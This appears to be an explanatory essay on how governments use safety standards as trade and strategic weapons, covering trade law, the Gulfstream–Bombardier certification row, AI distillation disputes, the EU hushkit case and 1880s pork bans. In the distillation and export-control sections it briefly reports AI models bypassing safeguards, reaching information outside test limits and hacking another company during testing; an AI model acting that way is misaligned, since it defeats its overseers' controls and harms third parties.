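# Weaponisation of safety standards in great-power technology rivalry, and how to prevent it

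## What are safety standards, and what counts as weaponising them?

A safety standard is an agreed specification meant to keep a product or process from harming people. It might set how hot a heater's casing may get, how an aircraft's fuel system must behave in ice, or how a laboratory should test an AI model before release. Governments turn many of these specifications into law, and foreign firms must then show compliance before they can sell there. A government can therefore use safety rules for purposes other than safety, such as shielding its own manufacturers, holding back a rival state, or trading a safety approval for something else it wants. Critics call this the weaponisation of safety standards. The stakes have grown as the United States, China and the European Union compete over AI, telecommunications and other technologies they regard as strategic. The German Marshall Fund's *Technology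 Standards as Foreign Policy* (2026) describes international standards-setting as a decisive influence on geopolitical power.

In ordinary speech, "safety standard" can mean either advice or law, but trade law separates the two. The World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade defines a "standard" as a document from a recognised body with voluntary compliance, and a "technical regulation" as a document with mandatory compliance. "Conformity assessment" means the procedures for determining whether a product meets either, including sampling, testing, inspection and approval.

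### From specification to sale

Suppose a firm in country A makes a home battery, a wall-mounted box that stores solar power, and wants to sell it in country B. The hazard is a fire that starts when one cell overheats and ignites the cells next to it.

B's standards body convenes a committee of manufacturers, fire engineers and insurers. The committee could write a design standard, which prescribes how to build the product, such as with a steel case at least two millimetres thick. Or it could write a performance standard, which prescribes a result but not the method, such as that no flame may leave the case for an hour after one cell ignites. A's firm puts a plastic case around cells that hardly burn. Its battery would pass the performance standard but fail the design standard, even though its fire risk is the same either way.

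The WTO agreement contains a code of good practice for this stage. A standards body that accepts the code agrees to treat foreign products no less favourably than domestic ones, to base its standards on international ones where they exist, to allow at least 60 days for comments on a draft, and to prefer performance requirements to design requirements. Most of these duties have exceptions. The preference for performance applies "wherever appropriate", the body may depart from an international standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate, and it may shorten the comment period when a safety problem is urgent. These exceptions are sensible, since a country with a wave of house fires should not have to wait two months, but they leave a good deal to the judgement of B's committee.

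At this stage A's firm can legally ignore the standard, though shops and insurers may insist on it. B's ministry can then write the standard into law, making it a technical regulation. The ministry chooses which batteries the law covers, when it takes effect and whether it exempts models already on sale. Such an exemption, called a grandfather clause, spares B's established makers the cost of complying, which newcomers must still bear.

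A laboratory then has to test the battery. An accreditation body decides which laboratories may do this, and the laboratory may have some choice over how many batteries to burn and in what conditions. If B accepts tests only from its own two laboratories and both have a nine-month queue, A's firm loses most of a year, even though the text of the law treats everyone alike. Mutual recognition, an agreement under which countries accept each other's tests or certificates, would let the firm avoid the queue, but B would have to trust A's laboratories.

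After receiving the test report, an official issues the certificate, refuses it or attaches conditions, and this decision can take judgement. In 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) conditionally certified two business jets, the Gulfstream G700 and G800. Newsday (2026) reported that the manufacturer had until the end of 2026 to prove that the planes function properly where ice may form in the fuel system. Canada's regulator had still not certified the jets in January 2026. Competent regulators can disagree about such a question in good faith.

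Even after A's firm has a certificate, B's customs officers and inspectors decide which of its shipments to open, and the regulator can later withdraw approval.

### Four forms of weaponisation

To weaponise a safety standard is to cite safety to gain a commercial or strategic advantage that the safety benefit does not justify. A rule that causes a rival heavy losses but prevents many deaths does not qualify, even if the minister who signed it welcomed those losses. A related term, "pretext", describes a stated safety reason that does not explain why a government adopted a measure, or why the measure takes the form it does.

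In the crudest form of weaponisation, a government invents or exaggerates the hazard. Based on one video, B announces that A's batteries explode and closes its border to them. Evidence can in principle settle this kind of dispute, because an independent laboratory can test the batteries.

Selective regulation of a real hazard is harder to expose, because every safety claim behind it may be true. Batteries do catch fire, for example, but B might ban A's battery chemistry after three fires while allowing a domestic chemistry with the same record. Or B might inspect every imported battery but only one in a thousand domestic ones. Exposing this requires comparing how B treats A's products with how it treats comparable products of its own, because further tests of A's products would not reveal the unequal treatment.

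A government can also use a safety approval, or a ban, as a bargaining chip. In an unusually open example, on 29 January 2026 President Donald Trump threatened Canada with a 50% tariff on aircraft and said the United States would decertify all Canadian-made planes (Price and Gillies, 2026, *Trump expands trade war with Canada, threatening 50% aircraft tariff*). He said he was "hereby decertifying" the Global Express jets made by Bombardier, Gulfstream's direct rival, in retaliation for Canada's refusal to certify the Gulfstream jets. The US register had 150 Global Express jets in service. John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, told Price and Gillies that decertification for trade reasons does not happen, and called the threat a smokescreen.

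Each government presented its conduct as ordinary regulation. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, asked whether foreign authorities put as many resources into American products as his agency puts into theirs (Bloomberg Government, *FAA Backs Trump's Attacks on Canada Over Airplane Certifications*, 2026). Canada's transport minister, Steven MacKinnon, said he does not interfere in certification, though he had been in touch with the manufacturers (Bloomberg Government, *Canada Seeks to Resolve Gulfstream Dispute After Trump Threat*, 2026). Within weeks Canada approved two older Gulfstream models, followed in late February by the G700 and G800, while the FAA's icing question was still open.

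The timing suggests that the threat worked, but it does not show that Canadian engineers lowered their requirements. They may have been close to a decision anyway, and the FAA itself had accepted the planes on conditions. There is less doubt about the American side, because the president publicly tied the airworthiness status of one company's aircraft to its competitor's commercial fortunes.

The remaining form involves no product: a state withholds safety help or safety talks to put pressure on a rival over another issue. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China's *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) listed eight responses, including suspending climate talks and cancelling meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, where the American and Chinese armed forces discuss how to avoid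 accidents at sea. Two years later, China put off a new round of nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. A US spokesman replied that this "undermines strategic stability" (Liang, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, 2024).

Diplomats call the practice issue linkage, meaning that progress on one subject depends on concessions in another. The Biden administration preferred to keep nuclear non-proliferation separate from other disputes with China, an approach that DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* calls "compartmentalization". Beijing saw this separation as less neutral, and its spokesman said that the arms sales to Taiwan had themselves spoiled the political atmosphere for talks.

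Linkage does not always stop cooperation. In July 2026, analysts told Reuters that US sanctions on Chinese AI firms might provoke retaliation that would prevent a planned dialogue on AI safety (*As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts*, 2026). In late September, the US and Chinese governments nonetheless agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

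The threat to Bombardier and the cancelled talks fit the definition of weaponisation only loosely, because neither depended on a false claim about a hazard. They still belong with it because in each case a state used something that exists for safety to bargain or punish in another dispute.

### Why motives are usually mixed

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the American economist Bruce Yandle, gives the standard account of mixed motives. While reviewing proposed federal regulations for the US government in the 1970s, Yandle was surprised to find that many of the officials who chose expensive rules understood economics, and that some of the companies affected feared he would succeed in getting rid of the rules. He explained this by analogy with the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported those laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally,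 supported them because their legal competitors had to close for the day.

Yandle argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that a durable rule of this sort needs both groups. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can state in public, and the bootleggers provide money. The two groups can disagree over details. A ban on Sunday drinking would suit many Baptists but would not help a bootlegger, who wants less competition without a fall in demand for alcohol.

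Yandle's best example is the US Clean Air Act of 1977, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, costly equipment that cleans the exhaust, even if the plant burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did interests tied to the high-sulphur coal of the eastern states, because a plant burning clean western coal would still have to pay for a scrubber. The pollution was real, but it does not explain why plants burning clean coal needed scrubbers.

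Governments can also act as bootleggers. Yandle cast the European Union as one in the climate negotiations of the late 1990s, because its leaders resisted an emissions-trading scheme that would have made compliance cheaper for the United States. They may also have sincerely wanted Americans to cut emissions at home, and the two motives are hard to tell apart from outside. In the battery example, B's fire brigades may want the steel-case rule because they have seen the fires, its manufacturers may want it because they already use steel cases, and the ministry may listen to both.

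The fact that a safety standard benefits domestic firms is weak evidence that it has been weaponised, because standards written in good faith often benefit them too. The firms may have sat on the committee that wrote the standard, or their customers may have demanded the safer product years earlier. ECAEF's opinion piece *Is the EU weaponizing standards?* relies on this kind of evidence when it observes that EU rules "align neatly" with the interests of major European industries and treats regulation as a tool of industrial policy, although it grants that the concerns behind the rules may be genuine.

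In one of Yandle's examples, court decisions and regulations to protect the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest to loggers in the early 1990s. Timber prices soared, and the Weyerhaeuser Corporation, which had restricted logging on only 320,000 acres of its own land, earned $86.6 million in one quarter, 81% more than a year before. Those profits explain why a timber company might welcome the owl's protection, but they aren't evidence of whether the owl needed the forest.

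The form of a rule is a better clue to its purpose than who benefits from it, but it is not conclusive. Yandle's list of warning signs includes design standards, stricter limits for new plants than for old ones, and grandfather clauses. Yet his 1983 article also notes that officials may choose crude, uniform rules for innocent reasons, because such rules are easier to monitor and leave fewer decisions to get wrong. *Bootleggers & Baptists: The Experience of Another Regulatory Economist* (2018), a later official's review of the theory, finds the pattern universal but adds that the winning moral argument can vary dramatically from one administration to the next. Between great powers, national security is an obvious candidate for that argument. When both kinds of supporter are present, separating a real safety measure from a pretext takes more than checking who profits, and a section below covers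 how to do it.

### When the supplier is the hazard

The battery example has so far assumed that the danger comes from the battery itself. Suppose now that the battery passes every fire test but takes software updates from the maker's servers in A. In a crisis, A's government could order the firm to switch off every unit in B. Testing a sample in a laboratory cannot rule this out, because the risk depends on what the supplier may do later. An origin-based rule, which applies because of who made a product or where, can be a genuine response to this kind of risk.

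China reasons this way about American chips. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* that Chinese authorities do not want Chinese AI built on them because this would create a vulnerability that Washington could exploit at any time. They prefer weaker chips from Huawei and other domestic suppliers to permanent dependence on the United States. This concern applies even if the American chips have no defects.

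But the same origin-based rule also protects Huawei from a stronger competitor. Ruhlig (2023), in testimony on technology ties with China, distinguished among risks to national security, competitiveness, supply chains and a country's norms. The distinction is useful even when one rule affects several of these risks. If B excludes A's connected batteries, it can cite the risk of remote shutdown through the servers. If it also excludes A's batteries that have no network connection, that risk no longer explains the ban.

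### Open-weight models and distillation

An open-weight model is an AI model that other people can download and run because its developer has released the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. The developer cannot recall them after release. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is an open-weight model. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) says that Kimi K3's release in July 2026 made a year of unsettled policy questions urgent all at once.

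Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, which costs less than building the same abilities from scratch. A developer can do this by sending the stronger model a very large number of requests and training on the replies. In July, US officials accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Fable 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic.

People on each side describe distillation in terms that already judge it. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) defines it as something companies do with false accounts. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce calls it a neutral method that developers worldwide use, including American ones, and accuses Washington of a double standard. The technique is separate from the means of access, since a developer can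 distil a model with or without its owner's permission.

The ministry is in effect alleging selective regulation. Gao and Huang (2026) allege exaggerated hazard in *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI*, published in the same Chinese state newspaper, the *Global Times*. They accuse the United States of spreading fear about Chinese models. One of their examples is a security firm's allegation that Kimi K3 bypassed safeguards and reached information outside the limits of a test. They object to how Western media and think tanks frame such stories. Repeating the test could help to settle the separate question of whether the firm was right.

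### Where export controls fit

For years the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to limit China's access to them. When a government openly uses an export control to slow a rival, and nobody offers a safety reason for it, the control is strategic competition rather than weaponisation of safety standards. Such a control may be wise or foolish. MacCarthy calls the chip controls "a policy of the past" that only speeds China towards self-sufficiency.

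The case changes when someone defends a control as a safety measure, as Hansen does for restrictions aimed at distillation. She starts from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models circumvented controls during testing and hacked another company, Hugging Face. She proposes a federal law against the theft of AI models and sanctions on the Chinese laboratories involved in distillation, which she argues would give the United States time to develop its own models safely. But slowing a Chinese competitor does not by itself contain an American model, so her argument depends on American companies spending the extra time on safety and not simply on extending their lead. If they don't, the restriction brings a strategic advantage but no safety benefit to weigh against the harm to the Chinese competitor.

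Limits on computing power raise a similar problem when governments justify them by the danger that AI could help someone build weapons or mount cyberattacks. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that the amount of computing power is an unstable substitute for defining that danger and testing for it. It favours testing what a model can do, but concedes that a central testing body could give an advantage to whoever has privileged access to it. A company waiting for that body to test its model would be in much the same position as the battery maker in the laboratory queue.

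## How can a safety rule work against a foreign rival?

A safety rule can hurt a foreign firm and help its domestic competitors without banning the foreign product. It can make the product more expensive, delay it by a year or put buyers off. Economists call the general tactic raising rivals' costs. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) described its use between private companies and compared it with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive others out, giving up money now for uncertain profits later. A company that raises its rivals' costs can profit immediately, even if none of them leaves the market, because firms with higher costs cut their output. Salop and Scheffman also noted that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the company that benefits.

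### Compliance costs

Suppose a safety test costs 10 million, and every manufacturer must pay for it once. A domestic firm that sells 1,000,000 units pays 10 per unit, while a foreign firm that sells 50,000 units in the same market pays 200 per unit. The rule and the fee are the same for both firms, so the difference comes entirely from how many units each sells in that market. Large sales at home don't help the foreign firm unless the regulator accepts a test it has already passed there.

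A one-off cost like this mainly affects whether a firm enters the market. Once the foreign firm has spent the 10 million, each extra unit costs it the same to sell as before, so it has no new reason to raise its price. But it will stay out if it expects to earn only 150 per unit before paying for the test. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory dealt mostly with costs that rise with every unit sold.

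A safety rule that requires inspection of every imported unit can raise foreign firms' costs more than domestic firms' costs. In Salop and Scheffman's model, a dominant firm gains if the market price rises by more than its own average cost. Suppose inspections add 20 to the cost of each foreign unit and 5 to each domestic one, and the market price rises by 12 as foreign firms cut back. The domestic firm then earns 7 more on every unit, so it may lobby for the rule even though it raises its own costs. But if buyers can easily do without the product, the price will hardly rise, and the domestic firm will earn almost 5 less on every unit.

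A safety test can be necessary even if it burdens some sellers more than others. A battery that sells in small numbers can burn down a house as easily as a popular one, and exempting small sellers would let in untested products. Mutual recognition would remove much of the disadvantage while keeping the test.

### Design requirements

A design standard can place nearly all the cost of compliance on foreign firms. The steel-case rule for home batteries would cost domestic manufacturers nothing if they already used steel, but the foreign firm that uses plastic cases would have to redesign its product, retool its factory and perhaps give up the advantage of its safer cells.

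Regulators still have honest reasons to prescribe designs. Yandle noted that design rules are easier to monitor, and they may be the only option when nobody knows how to measure the hazard.

A performance standard does not guarantee fairness either, because somebody has to choose the pass mark and the test conditions. If domestic batteries do best in hot rooms and foreign ones in cold rooms, the test temperature may determine which ones pass. But the bias is easier to find in a performance standard, since a critic can repeat the test at another temperature and publish the results.

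### Delay

A firm loses sales while it waits in a long queue for approval. If a product sells for three years before a newer model replaces it, a nine-month wait takes away a quarter of its selling life. Meanwhile the firm pays for staff, stock and an idle production line. Domestic firms may wait in the same queue, but a grandfather clause lets them keep selling their existing models while they wait.

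A single slow approval proves little, because officials can nearly always point to an unanswered technical question, and sometimes the question is legitimate, as with the Gulfstream jets. A record of foreign applicants waiting much longer than domestic ones with similar products would be better evidence.

### Official warnings

A government can also hurt sales of a product without regulating it. If a ministry announces that it is investigating the safety of a foreign battery, insurers may raise their premiums and shops may delay their orders. The manufacturer has no decision to appeal, and its customers may not return even if the inquiry finds nothing wrong. The effect is strongest for products that last for years, since buyers have to guess whether they will still be able to use, repair or resell them.

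A ministry that suspects a real danger should say so without waiting for proof, so a warning based on incomplete evidence is not in itself suspicious. It becomes more suspicious if the ministry won't publish the evidence, sets no date for finishing its inquiry, or ignores similar reports about domestic products.

### Control of an approval that others depend on

The channels described so far work inside one country's market, but a government has wider power if other countries rely on its decisions. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, attribute this power to the way international networks of money, goods and information tend to develop hubs, which have far more connections than other points. A state with authority over a hub can collect information that passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut an adversary off, which they call the chokepoint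 effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponised interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

A state can use a network hub on its territory against a rival only if it also has the legal authority and domestic institutions to give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States and its allies could use financial messaging, the system through which banks arrange transfers, both to gather information and to cut other states out, as long as they agreed among themselves. On the internet, the United States could oblige companies to hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions through which to demand that they cut other states out.

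Their two cases were finance and the internet, but the argument also applies to product safety when many countries accept one regulator's certificate. If forty countries rely on country B's battery certificate and do no testing of their own, a refusal in B closes forty-one markets. B's officials also see every applicant's design drawings and failure records. The countries have a good reason for this arrangement, which avoids forty-one rounds of tests, but it also gives B its leverage. B's law may limit the danger. If the regulator can refuse a certificate only on safety grounds, and a court can review the refusal, a president who wants to punish a foreign manufacturer will find the power hard to use.

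Other scholars doubt that such power lasts. Farrell and Newman cite the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who argued that global networks have several possible hubs and that gaps in them fill over time. The forty countries could build their own laboratories or turn to another regulator, but that would take years and bring back the duplicate testing that the shared certificate had spared them.

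### Why a government adopts a rule that does more harm than good

To illustrate the incentive, suppose a rule avoids harm worth 20 in the home country but costs domestic buyers 30 in higher prices. It also raises the home firm's profit by 15 and costs the foreign firm 25.

| Effect of the rule | Home country | Foreign country |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided | +20 | 0 |
| Cost to domestic buyers | −30 | 0 |
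| Extra profit for the home firm | +15 | 0 |
| Loss to the foreign firm | 0 | −25 |
| Total | +5 | −25 |

As a safety measure alone, the rule fails because it costs buyers more than the harm it avoids, leaving the home country with a loss of 10. The extra profit turns that loss into a gain of 5, but the two countries together lose 20.

A government that ignores foreign losses will adopt this rule, even if its officials are neither corrupt nor hostile. They may just be counting the effects on their own citizens, who elect the government and pay for it. Domestic politics also favours the rule. The loss of 30 is spread across a great many buyers, each of whom loses little, while one firm stands to gain 15 and can afford to lobby. It often does so alongside people who sincerely want the protection, as in Yandle's account of bootleggers and Baptists.

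The same government may reject a better rule. Suppose a performance standard prevented the same harm, cost buyers only 16, and left the foreign firm's profits unchanged. The home country would gain 4, which would also be the combined gain for the two countries. A government counting only domestic effects would still prefer the first rule, which is worth 5 to it, even though the second would leave the two countries together 24 better off than the first.

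If the foreign government responds with the same kind of rule, each country gains 5 from its own rule and loses 25 from the other's, so each ends up 20 worse off. Neither would gain by dropping its rule alone. Holding back benefits a country only if it leads the other to hold back too, which is why governments sign trade agreements and threaten to retaliate.

Strategic rivalry strengthens the incentive, because a government may regard the other country's loss as a benefit. If it values each unit of foreign loss at half a unit of domestic gain, the rule is worth 17.5 to it instead of 5. It would adopt the rule even if the home firm earned nothing extra, since the rule would still be worth 2.5 (20 − 30 + 12.5).

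### The hushkit rule

The European Union and the United States had a dispute of this kind over aircraft noise from the late 1990s to 2002. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets noise limits for aircraft in an annex to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. Chapter 3 of the annex, adopted in 1977, is stricter than Chapter 2. In 1990 ICAO called for countries to phase out Chapter 2 aircraft by 2002, and the US Congress set an earlier deadline of the end of 1999.

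American airlines met their deadline largely with hushkits, packages of modifications that make an old jet quiet enough for Chapter 3. *Aircraft Hushkits*, a report for the US Congress (Fischer, 2000), explains that the airlines had been losing money and that a hushkit cost a couple of million dollars or less, while the smallest new jet cost more than $30 million. Of the 1,634 hushkitted single-aisle aircraft in the world, 1,361 flew in North America and 186 in Europe.

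European officials expected the American airlines to replace their hushkitted aircraft soon and sell them abroad. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive* (1998) counted only 36 such aircraft on the registers of EU countries, 1.5% of the fleet. It acknowledged that they were not yet a problem and stated that one aim was to prevent more from being transferred from the United States.

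*Council Regulation (EC) No 925/1999* (Council of the European Union, 1999) stopped member states from adding these modified aircraft to their registers. From April 2002 it would also keep foreign-registered ones out of EU airports unless they had already been flying there. The Council adopted the regulation in April 1999 but delayed applying it until 4 May 2000 to leave time for talks with the United States.

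The regulation identified the aircraft by their engines' by-pass ratio, which is the mass of air that flows around a jet engine's core divided by the mass that passes through the core, where fuel is burned. A higher ratio lowers the average speed of the exhaust, which makes the engine quieter and more economical. The regulation applied to modified aircraft with a ratio below three, but an old aircraft was not covered if its owner completely replaced its engines with new ones at or above three. This was a design standard, whereas ICAO's limits were performance standards expressed in decibels.

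### The argument about noise

The Commission had good evidence that hushkitted aircraft were louder than modern ones. ICAO's procedure measures noise at three points around a runway and lets an aircraft offset an excess at one point with a lower reading at another. By the Commission's figures, hushkitted aircraft ranged from 0.1 decibels over the Chapter 3 limit to 4.6 decibels under it, while aircraft in current production were 6.6 to 26.8 decibels under. The Commission also said that hushkitted aircraft could use 50% more fuel at full take-off power and emitted about 30% more hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides around airports.

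The American government replied that the aircraft met the limit everyone had agreed on. It also pointed out that some newer aircraft with the same by-pass ratio were free to fly because their makers had designed them for Chapter 3 from the start. The International Trade Administration's *U.S. to Initiate Formal Complaint Against EU On Hushkits* (2000) argued that the regulation would not reduce noise and would let noisier aircraft keep operating. Nearly all the affected aircraft were American, as were all the major hushkit producers. The government also alleged that American replacement engines commonly had ratios below 3, while European ones started at 3.1.

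An Irish company, Omega Air, took the argument to court. It planned to fit old Boeing 707s with new American engines that had a by-pass ratio of 1.74. It forecast that these aircraft would be the quietest in its comparison on landing, while the loudest, a Boeing 767-200, had a ratio of 4.8. But the refitted 707s had not yet gone through certification tests, and the same forecasts showed them to be much noisier when measured from the side.

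The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court of 12 March 2002* (2002) upheld the regulation. The court relied on Commission data showing that noise fell by 20 to 25 decibels between the 1960s and the early 1990s as by-pass ratios rose. It accepted that one engineering criterion was simpler to apply than separate limits for noise, fuel use and emissions, and it found no evidence of discrimination against American companies. But the court applied a lenient test, asking only whether the Council had made a manifest error, and said it would have liked a fuller explanation of why the Council chose a ratio of three.

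Judging by the Commission's own figures, the Council could probably have used a performance standard. A requirement to be at least 5 decibels below the Chapter 3 limit would have excluded every hushkitted aircraft in its range and none of those in current production. It would have let Omega prove its case with a noise test. It would also have excluded any aircraft originally built to Chapter 3 that only just complied, which the regulation exempted. The court defended that exemption as protecting airlines that had bought such aircraft in good faith. The noise problem was real, but it does not fully explain why the Council based the rule on an engine ratio.

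### Who stood to lose

By January 2000, months before the regulation applied, American industry was already putting its losses at about $2 billion, so much of the alleged damage came from what airlines and aircraft buyers expected to happen. Fischer reports that most of the sum was for lost hushkit sales and the rest for the lower resale value of aircraft that could no longer go to Europe.

The estimate deserves some doubt because the industry gave few details of how it reached the figure. Fischer also says that most of the aircraft that would ever get hushkits already had them, which is hard to reconcile with such large lost sales. An aircraft valuation firm he cites thought the market for hushkitted aircraft was small and Europe's fear of an influx overblown, so the small market weakened both governments' arguments.

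Protectionism does not explain all of the politics. Airbus, the European manufacturer with the most obvious interest in getting rid of old Boeings, opposed the regulation because its customers wanted to know that no government would suddenly ground their aircraft. European airports, under pressure from nearby residents, seem to have had more influence on the regulation. The EU had also wanted a stricter Chapter 4 noise standard for years and believed that Washington was blocking it. Fischer reports that some observers saw the hushkit rule as partly retaliation for this, or as an attempt to speed up agreement on the stricter standard.

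### The complaint and the settlement

Political pressure came well before any legal case. In March 1999 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have banned Concorde, the supersonic airliner flown by British Airways and Air France, if the EU went ahead with the regulation. Later that month the EU postponed adopting it by a few weeks, and then delayed its application by a year.

When the talks failed, the United States filed a complaint with ICAO on 14 March 2000 under Article 84 of the Chicago Convention, which lets ICAO's governing Council, then made up of 33 states, decide disputes about the treaty. The complaint was formally against the EU's member states, because the EU did not belong to ICAO. The United States alleged that the regulation departed from ICAO's performance standards, discriminated between aircraft by country of registration, and mainly harmed American interests.

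Before answering these charges, the Europeans asked the Council to dismiss the case on procedural grounds. Flight International reported their arguments that the United States had not negotiated enough or used the European courts, and that the convention did not allow the remedy it wanted. The Council rejected these objections in November 2000. Agence Europe's *ICAO rejects motion of admissibility by EU against US complaint* (2000) reported that the Europeans now had to prepare their arguments on substance. The ruling established only that the case could continue, though American officials called it a victory, according to Aviation Week. The Council also urged the two sides to talk, and its president, Assad Kotaite, later mediated between them, as the journalist Alan George reported.

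To resolve the hush-kit dispute, ICAO's member states unanimously adopted a "balanced approach" at their assembly in October 2001. Under it, a country should consider quieter aircraft, land-use planning and changes to flight procedures as well as restrictions on who may fly. AIN's *EU-U.S. hush-kit battle ends in 'balanced approach' pact* reports that the resolution urged states not to restrict Chapter 3 aircraft except as part of this approach. According to AIN, ICAO also settled on a Chapter 4 noise limit for new aircraft from 2006, 10 decibels stricter than the existing one.

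The EU then replaced its regulation with a directive that let airports act individually. After assessing the costs and benefits and considering other measures, an airport with a noise problem could restrict "marginally compliant" aircraft, those no more than 5 decibels below the Chapter 3 limit. It could remove at most 20% of them a year. The European Parliament's *Noise-related operating restrictions at Community airports* (2002) records a vote of 476 to 43 for the directive on 13 March 2002. The court had upheld the old regulation one day earlier, and the ban on foreign aircraft was due to start less than three weeks later. The EU repealed the regulation that month, before ICAO's Council had ruled on the substance of the complaint.

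The EU gave up its general ban, but noisy airports could still phase out hushkitted aircraft, because the new 5-decibel threshold covered the whole range of them in the Commission's 1998 figures. The larger change was that the rule now used a measured noise level instead of an engine design. Critics still saw the outcome as a European defeat. Knorr and Arndt (2002) wrote in *'Noise wars'* that the EU "gave in". The head of the European airports' association said that ICAO had bowed to American pressure, and in Flight International's *ACI lambasts EC as it backs down on noise* he complained that each airport would now make its own rules.

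American pressure probably did more than ICAO to get the EU to negotiate, since the first delays came a year before the complaint. The ban due in April 2002 then gave both governments a deadline. ICAO could not easily have forced a settlement, and Fischer doubted that it had a suitable remedy even if the United States won. It helped by offering terms that both sides could accept: an agreed way of measuring noise, a mediator, and a new international policy that let the EU repeal its rule without abandoning people who lived near airports. Its Council also refused to dismiss the complaint, so the EU lost its easiest way of avoiding the argument.

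This was a dispute between allies. Abbott (2003), in *US-EU Disputes over Technical Barriers to Trade and the "Hushkits" Dispute*, found that it was the only transatlantic disagreement over technical regulations that had led to formal proceedings. Neither government said the other's aircraft threatened its national security, and neither was trying to weaken the other militarily. Both accepted ICAO's noise measurements, so they could settle on a decibel level. Strategic rivals might also accept the measurements but refuse to settle, if one cared more about damaging the other than about quieter airports.

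## What do disputes over food and telecommunications show?

Governments arguing over food or telecommunications have often lacked the alliance and the agreed measurements that helped settle the hushkit dispute. In the 1880s Germany and the United States disagreed about whether American pork was diseased, and in 2023 China rejected an international agency's findings on water from the Fukushima nuclear plant. Buyers of telecoms equipment may also distrust the supplier's government.

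### American pork in Europe

Trichinosis is an illness that people catch from undercooked meat, usually pork, containing a parasitic roundworm. Its effects range from stomach pains to death. According to the National Agricultural Library's *Trichinellosis (Trichinosis) Timeline*, Italy, Austria-Hungary, Spain, Germany, Romania, Greece and Denmark banned American pork between 1879 and 1888 on the ground that it carried the parasite. France did the same in 1881. Germany banned sausages in 1880 and extended the ban to nearly all American pork in 1883. German press articles preserved in U.S. State Department records opposed the wider ban but accepted the one on sausages, because inspectors could hardly examine meat in that form.

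The German government had a respectable scientific case. The pathologist Rudolf Virchow had studied the disease in the 1850s and 1860s and campaigned successfully for laws requiring inspectors to check slaughtered pigs under a microscope. The German states employed more than 18,000 of these inspectors, mostly minor officials with brief training. American Heritage's *Beef, Pork, And History* takes this account from the historians Suellen Hoy and Walter Nugent, who gave the German health claim more credit than earlier writers had. German farmers had to have their pigs inspected, so the chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, could reasonably ask why uninspected American pork should be exempt.

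American officials denied there was a problem. A study for the State Department put the infestation rate of American hogs far below that of any other country, and diplomats told France that American packing and curing made the meat safer than European pork. But a commission appointed by President Chester Arthur found that the parasite was not uncommon in American hogs. The economic historian Alan Olmstead argued in *First Line of Defense* (2009) that trichinosis was far more widespread than people generally believed.

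It was less clear that American pork was making many Germans ill. The US Secretary of Agriculture later searched German medical literature and found 4,596 cases and 262 deaths in the fifteen years from 1881. The ban was in force for more than half of that time. In 1898 the American scientist Charles W. Stiles investigated in Germany and found no evidence that American pork was the source. Both men worked for a government with an export trade to defend, but the German authorities kept reporting cases even though they inspected their own pigs.

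German pig farmers, especially the large landowners, gained from the ban because American pork usually sold for less than theirs. Bismarck wanted their representatives' votes in parliament, and Hoy and Nugent do not claim he was indifferent to this benefit. Poorer Germans lost a source of cheap meat. Italy's ban was less selective. According to a history on the website Greener Pasture, it covered only American pork in February 1879 but applied to pork from almost everywhere within three months. Fear of disease explains that expansion better than hostility to American exporters does, though the wider ban also shielded Italian farmers from foreign competition.

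The United States at first responded with anger. Aaron Sargent, its minister in Berlin, ignored his consuls' reports that Germans were worried about disease and called for retaliation so stridently that Washington replaced him in 1884. Some American hog breeders saw more profit in inspection. The *Breeder's Gazette* predicted that a national inspection system would open every foreign port within a month. Inspection bills failed in Congress in 1886 and 1888, partly because some members thought federal meat inspection tyrannical. Meanwhile, American pork exports to Europe fell from $70 million to $43 million.

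European governments responded differently. The French Chamber of Deputies voted in March 1882 to replace France's ban with inspection, yet the American minister in Paris was still forwarding letters on "the pork question" in a dispatch of July 1890 (*Mr. Reid to Mr. Blaine*). Germany tried to close a gap in its ban. The American minister in Copenhagen reported in a dispatch of October 1887 that much American pork was reaching Germany repackaged as Danish (*Mr. Anderson to Mr. Bayard*). The German government had complained to Denmark of trichinosis cases in Hamburg, which it blamed on this pork.

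In August 1890, Congress finally passed a law directing the new Bureau of Animal Industry to inspect and certify salted pork and bacon for export. The law also let the president exclude German goods if Germany was still not satisfied. Another law in 1891 extended inspection to live cattle and beef, and Germany lifted its ban that September. *Beef, Pork, And History* takes the repeal as a sign that Germany's health concerns were sincere. Trade probably played a part too, because that summer the two governments also agreed that German sugar would keep entering the United States duty-free.

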